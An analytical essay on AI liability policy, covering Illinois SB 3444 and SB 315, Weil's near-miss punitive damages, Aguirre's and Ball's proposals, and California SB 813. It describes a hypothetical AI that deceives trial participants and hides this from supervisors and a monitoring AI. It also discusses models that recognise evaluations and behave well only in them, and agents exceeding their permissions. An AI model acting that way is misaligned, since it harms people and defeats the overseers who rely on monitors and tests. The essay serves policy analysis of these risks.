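If a developer already has the bad result and releases the model unfixed, the shield saves it $30 million. If the result is worrying but not bad enough for a court to call the release reckless, the shield saves the developer the whole $50 million. In the example, once the developer knows about the fault, the risk that a court will find the release reckless still makes the fix worthwhile.

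With the liability shield, the developer does best by not finding out whether the fault exists, because it owes no damages for anything shallow tests miss. Without the shield, thorough testing is worth its cost as long as the developer sees more than about a 3 percent chance that the fault exists. The developer also writes its own protocol, so it can promise only shallow tests and still comply.

A reasonable argument for some kind of shield is that a company has less reason to hide bad results if publishing them can't lead to liability. Nuclear operators similarly speak more freely in confidential reviews. SB 3444 would have only partly removed the reason to hide bad results, because a frank report could still help to prove recklessness, and victims of smaller accidents could still use it to prove carelessness. Nuclear reviewers also look for problems that an operator would rather not find,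 whereas SB 3444 would have left developers to look for such problems themselves.

European countries could not offer the same protection against claims under the Directive, because the European Union forbids national laws that limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. Yet one way for a developer to qualify for immunity under SB 3444 was to agree to be bound by European safety requirements for AI.

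### Who supported the bill, and what happened to it

OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444. In April 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic opposed it, so the two companies disagreed about who should pay for a catastrophe. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time".

OpenAI changed its position on SB 3444 in May. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes written testimony in which OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor", the provision that would protect companies from liability if they met stated conditions. This was the central provision of the bill, which contained little else for OpenAI to support. OpenAI changed its position after public criticism, so the change is weak evidence of what it would accept if a similar provision attracted less attention.

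SB 3444 never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee, where bills start, on May 22. The day before, the Senate had passed a different AI bill, SB 315, by 52 votes to 5. The House passed SB 315 by 110 to 0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), which lists Cunningham among the bill's sponsors.

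### Compulsory audits under SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, while the trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* reports that New York had passed a similar audit requirement but removed it after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

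The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 1, 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it is following the framework. The framework must cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The audit would therefore cover at least some models that nobody sells.

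The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. Its report must describe any material departure from the framework and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and must generally explain what kind of information it removed and why.

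SB 315 does not shield developers from liability. It leaves existing legal remedies in place, but victims can't sue solely because a developer violated it. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The audit changes a company's decision about whether to test by making that decision visible. In the earlier example, a company expected to pay $3 million if it didn't test its product and $4 million if it did. If its framework promised the test, an auditor should notice that it was skipped. A $1 million penalty would cancel the company's saving, and a $3 million penalty the next year would make skipping the test clearly worse than running it.

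The penalties are too small to have the same effect when a developer could save $50 million by not testing. A published audit report could cost the developer more than the penalties would. In the example, victims had a 15 percent chance of recovering their losses. If that chance doubled because a report showed that the company had skipped a promised test, not testing would cost the company $6 million before any penalty. Regulators, insurers and customers could also read the report.

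Once a company has to create a record, it can improve that record only by doing better work. A careful developer also no longer has to worry that it alone is producing evidence for plaintiffs while its rivals avoid looking for problems. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, suggests that developers run a trial audit before 2028 to find and fix problems. A company would have much less reason to run a trial if it could avoid the real audit.

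The auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework, not whether its models are safe. A developer can still avoid an unwelcome finding by promising few tests when it writes the framework, instead of deciding not to test when it releases the model. The law limits this by requiring the framework to explain how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators and incorporates national and international standards. But it doesn't specify how thoroughly the company must test, and a detailed framework gives the auditor more opportunities to find a violation.

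The auditor may also be lenient in the hope of being rehired, since the law lets a developer choose a different firm the following year. The law also doesn't require the developer to list the tests it considered and rejected.

OpenAI has endorsed the similar laws of California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Only the Illinois law requires the audit, so a national standard based on what all three share would omit it.

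### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also voluntarily gave outside evaluators access inside the companies, though both kept some rights to redact what the evaluators publish. Evaluators who can study a developer's models and research can provide better evidence of alignment than a compliance audit can. They may also examine something the company's own framework overlooked. But Illinois law doesn't require either company to keep giving this access, and a redaction can leave readers unable to check the evidence behind a conclusion.

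An agreement about redactions covers what the evaluators publish, but a European court could still order the developer to give an injured person the relevant parts of the full report, with restrictions on who else may read them. If the developer refused, the court would presume that its product was defective.

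## Proposals to tie liability to the strength of safety evidence

SB 3444 would have protected developers that published safety documents, even if the documents described a dangerous model. Three other proposals would make a developer's liability depend on how dangerous its models are, or on what outsiders can confirm about that danger. Gabriel Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophes they risked but did not cause. Anthony Aguirre would treat the most capable systems as abnormally dangerous unless their developers proved otherwise. Dean Ball would protect certified developers from lawsuits over what users do with their models.

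To compare these, suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets. Each year its models have a 2 percent chance of doing $2 billion of harm and a 0.1 percent chance of doing $200 billion. A safety programme costing $40 million a year would halve both risks. It would prevent an expected

1% × $2bn + 0.05% × $200bn = $120m

of harm a year, so it is clearly worth having. But under ordinary strict liability the developer wouldn't buy it. A $200 billion accident can cost the developer only the $20 billion it owns, so the programme saves it just

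1% × $2bn + 0.05% × $20bn = $30m.

This limit is known as the judgment-proof problem. The other $90 million of expected benefit goes to people whom the developer could never have compensated.

### Charging for near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes combining strict liability with compulsory insurance and a new use of punitive damages. Developers would pay more after accidents they can afford, to make up for what they could not pay after a larger one.

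In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug can't recruit enough people honestly. It deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human supervisors and a weaker AI that monitors it. The drug harms 100 participants. Ordinary compensation is $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Weil would give each harmed participant a further $20 million in punitive damages, so that the developer pays for the whole risk.

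That award is too small if the accident itself was unlikely. If there was only a one in ten chance that the system would harm anyone in the trial, a $2 billion award costs the developer $200 million on average, a tenth of the risk it ran. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula that can correct for this. A plaintiff's punitive damages, S, are

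S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> ÷ C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> ÷ E<sub>A</sub>).

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total compensation the developer should have expected to owe for smaller accidents. The last term compares how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is tied to the catastrophic risk (E<sub>P</sub>) with the average for all injuries (E<sub>A</sub>).

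For the invented developer, N is 0.1 percent of the $180 billion it couldn't pay, or $180 million a year. C<sub>T</sub> is 2 percent of $2 billion, or $40 million. If the $2 billion accident happens and its injuries have an average connection to the larger risk, the punitive damages are

$180m × ($2bn ÷ $40m) = $9bn.

The developer pays $11 billion in all, which it can afford. Halving the chance of that payment saves it $110 million a year, and halving the chance of losing everything saves another $10 million. The programme is now worth $120 million to the developer, exactly what it is worth to everyone together. (Weil also suggests estimating C<sub>T</sub> from the harm the system has actually done. That would be easier, but it would bring back the shortfall in the clinical trial example.)

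The legal obstacles are large. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and resist awards many times larger than the compensation. The clinical trial award is $20 million for a $100,000 injury, or 200 times the compensation, although the award against the hypothetical developer is only four and a half times. Weil argues that state courts can change these rules, but he prefers legislation because developers need to know the rule before they decide what to deploy. The abstract of Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also mentions paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, which would make an award as large as the clinical trial one less odd.

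This kind of award has an advantage over ordinary punitive damages, which tend to punish a company for having known about a danger. Weil would base N on what a reasonable person would have estimated from the information the developer had or should have had. A developer that tested its model would therefore owe no more than one that should have tested and didn't, as long as jurors followed the formula and ignored their anger about the memos.

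### Asking a jury for a tiny probability

The formula requires someone to estimate N. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that a capable model would do it. If a model has a 20 percent chance of being able to bring down a power grid, and a 0.5 percent chance of trying if it can, the combined chance is 0.1 percent. The sum of these combined chances is a lower bound, because the evaluators will have missed some possibilities.

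A jury might not do this well. For the hypothetical developer, experts might reasonably disagree about whether the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.03 percent or 0.3 percent. Punitive damages would be $2.7 billion at the lower figure and $27 billion at the higher one, enough to bankrupt the company over a $2 billion accident.

Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate like this, even if nobody writes it down. A regulator has to make it before anything has gone wrong, while a jury can learn from the way the system failed. He overstates the jury's advantage, because he also says the accident shouldn't raise the estimate, which has to reflect what the developer could have known beforehand. The accident can do little more than help experts choose which catastrophes to examine.

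A better defence is that the estimate doesn't have to be accurate. With punitive damages of only $1 billion, a ninth of the correct amount, the programme would save the hypothetical developer $40 million, just enough to cover its cost. Overestimates are more harmful, because a developer that expected to lose all its assets in either accident would face an expected cost of $420 million a year, compared with $240 million of expected harm, and might withdraw a model worth keeping.

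### Preventing the small accident but not the large one

A developer could also reduce its punitive damages by preventing only the accidents that lead to them. Suppose a $10 million filter cuts the yearly chance of the $2 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent but does nothing about the catastrophe. The filter prevents an expected $20 million of harm, but if punitive damages stayed at $9 billion, it would save the developer $110 million in expected liability.

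Weil designed the formula to prevent this. The filter halves C<sub>T</sub> but does not change N, so the punitive damages double to $18 billion, and the filter saves the developer only the $20 million that it deserves. The elasticity term also directs more money to injuries whose precautions would most reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halved one kind of injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they would cut that risk by only a tenth, it is 0.2. A patient deceived by an agent might therefore receive five times the punitive damages of a patient whose agent misread a dosage table, even if their injuries were the same.

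But the correction works only while the developer can pay. If the chance of a small accident is 1 percent, compensation and punitive damages add up to the developer's entire $20 billion. A filter that cut the chance to 0.5 percent would raise the required punitive damages to $36 billion, which no court could collect. That filter would save the developer $120 million, as much as the real safety programme, while preventing only $30 million of harm. With these figures, the design works only if small accidents are at least ten times as likely as the catastrophe.

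Weil acknowledges that his approach works badly if such warnings are rare, though he sees no strong reason to expect them to be. His own example gives some reason for concern, because he says the clinical trial system could have done far more harm if it had hidden its misalignment until it had a better opportunity. The most dangerous systems may cause the fewest small accidents, and a developer that expected this would have little to fear from near-miss damages.

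### Compulsory insurance, and the case for negligence

Weil's insurance requirement helps with rare catastrophes because the developer pays premiums even if no accident has happened. The required cover would rise with the model's dangerous capabilities. A developer would not be allowed to deploy the model unless it persuaded an insurer to sell it an affordable policy or its investors to supply enough capital instead. Weil rejects a liability cap like the nuclear industry's for frontier AI because it would leave the worst losses with the public. He thinks the cap suits reactors, which engineers know how to make safe.

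The hypothetical developer would need $20 billion of cover, on top of its own assets, before the programme paid for itself. Even then, the insurer would have to be able to see whether the developer had bought the programme and price the policy accordingly. OpenAI reportedly obtained at most $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, so if a law required $20 billion today, compliance would depend mostly on how much capital a developer could raise.

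Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a developer better incentives than strict liability when an accident could bankrupt it. In his example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either accident would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, a jury might find that the developer took reasonable care by choosing the safer release, in which case the company would survive.

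Under negligence, the invented developer would be careless without the programme and would expect to pay $60 million a year. With the programme, it would have taken reasonable care and would owe nothing. The programme therefore saves it $60 million a year, twice as much as under ordinary strict liability, so the developer buys it.

That result depends on courts being able to recognise carelessness. If victims of a careless developer lose more than a third of their cases, the saving falls below $40 million. A negligence rule also gives the developer no reason to do more than a court would require. Weil's punitive damages are better on both counts if small accidents are common enough. Where small accidents are too rare and nobody will sell the insurance, Ramakrishnan has the better argument.

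He also warns that a company facing a ruinous judgment may take bigger risks to earn enough to pay it. Near-miss damages could make this worse. After a $2 billion accident, the hypothetical developer would owe $11 billion and have only $9 billion left to lose, giving it less reason to worry about the next catastrophe. One of Ramakrishnan's suggestions would reach beyond the company's assets. Officers and directors could be personally liable for a catastrophe, and the company could owe penalties or extra damages, if a comparable developer was using a specific precaution that theirs lacked and that might well have prevented the harm.

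### Dangerous unless the developer shows otherwise

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, focuses more on the burden of proof. He wants governments to prevent companies from building AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence and matches or exceeds top human ability. Until adequate regulation is in place, he wants legislatures to classify creating or operating an advanced system that combines all three as abnormally dangerous. Everyone responsible for the system would be strictly liable, and a victim could collect full damages from any of them. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and judges could halt activities that endangered the public.

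A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system belonged to a safer category:

- it used little computing power, at most a tenth of a proposed legal limit;
- it was weak, meaning roughly below human expert level at its intended tasks;
- it was narrow, with a fixed and limited set of tasks;
- it was passive, with little ability to act without direct human involvement, even after modest changes;
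- it was guaranteed to be safe, secure and controllable.

The developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. A government agency, or an auditor it had approved, would decide whether to accept the safety case. The only exception is computing power, for which a credible estimate would be enough. Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a stated probability of failure together with a reason to believe it, as engineers already provide in other fields where failures kill people.

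An agent that can only run kitchen appliances should qualify as narrow. But if its developer built it on a general-purpose model, the safety case would have to show that the agent couldn't easily do anything else.

Unlike SB 3444, this design gives a developer no liability protection for publishing a bad result, and a developer that doesn't investigate stays strictly liable. Victims could still sue for negligence after an approval. But the approval would be good evidence that the developer had been careful, so a mistaken approval could leave victims without compensation.

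The hypothetical developer would still not buy the safety programme. Even with the programme, its models would cause an expected $120 million of harm a year, which no honest agency would call negligible, so its safety case would not be approved. Without approval, the programme is worth $30 million, the same as under ordinary strict liability, instead of the $60 million it would be worth with approval.

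The rule therefore gives a strong incentive to developers close to the standard and a weak one to those far below it. Aguirre might not mind, since he hopes companies will not build such systems until they can make them controllable. But if they build them anyway, they should gain something by halving the risk. He also says liability is ultimately the wrong tool for large-scale risks and wants licensing to handle them instead.

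*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's summary of its model bill, goes further and proposes strict liability for catastrophic harm caused by frontier models. Such harm is defined to include at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. Developers could not use a model's unexpected behavior as a defense, and the summary lists no exemption for a good safety case. Developers would therefore have no reason to collect evidence merely to win an exemption, but strict liability alone can't make a company pay more than it has.

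### Certification in return for protection

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, has the opposite worry, that tort law will make developers pay for too much. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks AI will be as fundamental to the economy as telephone service. He also thinks intelligence has so many uses that almost any misuse is foreseeable, and he expects plaintiffs to sue whoever has the most money. If a business caused harm with Manus, a Chinese agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic, he thinks Anthropic would be the easiest target, whether or not it was to blame.

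The phone company is an imperfect comparison. It can't do much about fraud without listening to every call, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse and can watch for suspicious requests. Ball accepts that developers can do this, since he lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards that governance should encourage.

Under his plan, a government commission would license private certifiers. A developer could choose to join one, meet its technical standards and be audited every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort over harm from other people's misuse of its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer would remain liable for its own use of its models. OpenAI would therefore have had no protection for the break-in at Hugging Face, even with a certificate.

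Suppose that misuse causes all the harm in the example, and that without a certificate the developer would be strictly liable and expect to pay $60 million a year. If certification requires the $40 million programme, the developer saves $20 million by buying it. But it might also be able to spend $5 million on an imitation, with well-written policies and filters tuned to the certifier's usual tests. If the certifier can't tell the difference, the developer buys the imitation. The public then faces the same risk as before, and victims have lost their claims. With these figures, the certifier has to catch at least 58 percent of imitations before the real programme becomes cheaper.

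The table shows what the $40 million programme is worth to the developer under each rule.

| Rule | Annual saving from the programme | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strict liability | $30m | No |
| Negligence, if courts always recognise care | $60m | Yes |
| Strict liability with $9bn of near-miss damages | $120m | Yes |
| Aguirre's rule, if the programme doesn't earn approval | $30m | No |
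| Aguirre's rule, if it does | $60m | Yes |
| Certification that catches every imitation | $60m | Yes |
| Certification that catches none | $60m, but the $5m imitation saves as much | No |

Certification also can't be worth more than the liability it removes. If victims could win only half the time without it, the developer would expect to pay $30 million and wouldn't spend $40 million to avoid that. Ball's voluntary system therefore works only if uncertified developers face a serious threat of lawsuits. He suggests that legislatures could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million. This would protect the victims of large accidents, but the developer in this example would have no reason to join, because all its possible accidents are larger than that.

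Ball wants several certifiers to compete, partly so that they experiment with new methods and keep their costs down. Developers might then choose the most lenient one, so under his proposal the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and all of that certifier's clients would immediately lose protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier that accepted careless companies.

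That reason may be too weak. If a lenient certifier had a 5 percent chance of losing its licence each year, and its clients then went a year without protection, the expected cost to the invented developer would be $3 million, but it would save $35 million by buying the imitation. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a licence if doing so would expose most of the industry to lawsuits. It would be easier to penalize only the developer that deceived its certifier, and Ball's exception for deceit partly does this.

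### SB 813 in California

California legislators have considered a version of this idea in State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813. The bill's sponsor is Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 2025 text, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), describes civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a private body had certified. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an early version made an exception only for intentional misconduct. The bill would have given certified developers more protection than Ball proposed, since he would deny it to reckless developers and limit it to misuse.

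According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), by May 2025 the bill had replaced the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. This is a much smaller reward, because a plaintiff suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness. The presumption would have helped developers mainly where a court might otherwise infer carelessness from the accident itself.

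According to the California Legislature's analysis, the later text would create a state commission to designate "independent verification organizations". ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that the bill passed on August 30, 2026 and went to Governor Gavin Newsom. Sen. McNerney's office gives the votes as 37 to 0 in the Senate and 53 to 4 in the Assembly. Even without a statutory reward, either side could use an assessment by one of these organizations in court.

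### Models that recognise tests

Insurers, agencies, certifiers and juries would rely heavily on tests of how models behave. A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. Developers have reported signs that some of their models detect when they are being evaluated.

Suppose that one in ten models is dangerous, and that a test catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones and never fails a safe one. A model that passes has about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. But if dangerous models recognise the test 80 percent of the time and behave well whenever they do, the test catches only 18 percent of them. A model that passes would then have more than an 8 percent chance of being dangerous, yet its certificate would look the same.

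This would distort all three designs. An insurer would charge too little, an agency would accept safety cases it should reject, and a certifier would mistake good behaviour in tests for control. In Weil's formula, evaluators would underestimate the chance of a capable model doing something catastrophic. If they estimated 0.1 percent when the true figure was 0.5 percent, the punitive damages would be a fifth of what they should be. Developers could make this worse without lying, because a company whose liability depends on passing a test has less reason to check whether its model recognised the test.

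Some evidence doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Engineers can test whether a monitor stops a deliberately harmful agent, or whether a power cut-off works when an agent tries to get round it. Aguirre favours mathematical proofs that software has a stated property, for example that a human can shut it down. He wrote in 2025 that such proofs worked for short programs and simple properties, and he expected AI to extend them to the software around a model and perhaps to the model itself. A proof that the off switch works wouldn't show that anyone would notice a problem in time to use it, but it would remain true even if the model could tell when it was being tested.

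If a developer reports that its model often detects when it is being tested, the developer will have trouble persuading a jury that passing those tests was enough evidence of safety.

### Evidence that deserves legal weight

A test score should reduce a developer's liability only if better scores have been associated with fewer failures in real use. Accidents as rare as the ones in the example can't show this, because distinguishing a 1 percent yearly risk from a 2 percent one with reasonable confidence would take records from roughly 1,000 years of operation. But smaller failures are common enough to check. If a certifier predicts that an agent will exceed its permissions in three of every 10,000 tasks, and the logs later show 30, the certifier's next prediction should count for less. Ball similarly suggests that lawmakers could eventually judge certifiers by the number of injuries and property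 losses that their clients' models cause. Somebody would still have to show that the small failures have the same causes as the large ones, which is also the hardest part of estimating Weil's elasticities.

The developer also shouldn't be able to choose which results count. If a useless safeguard has a 20 percent chance of passing any one test by luck, a developer that runs ten independent tests has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one pass to publish. Courts and certifiers could give credit only for tests that the developer registered in advance or that someone else chose. They would also need to know which version of the model each test used and how many times the developer had adjusted the model in response to earlier results.

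Outsiders need to be able to repeat a developer's safety evaluation. A report that a monitor caught 99 percent of attacks is of little use if nobody else can see the attacks. An evaluator with access to the model and the original logs could try new attacks and look for signs that the model recognised the original ones. A finding that nobody outside the company can check would give the developer no protection from liability. A developer with good reason to keep material secret could show it to a court-appointed expert.

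Any protection should also be limited to the failures that the evidence covers. Thousands of tests showing that an agent doesn't turn on empty stoves could justify lighter liability if it causes a fire, but not if it drains a bank account, and not for anything done by a later model that wasn't given those tests.
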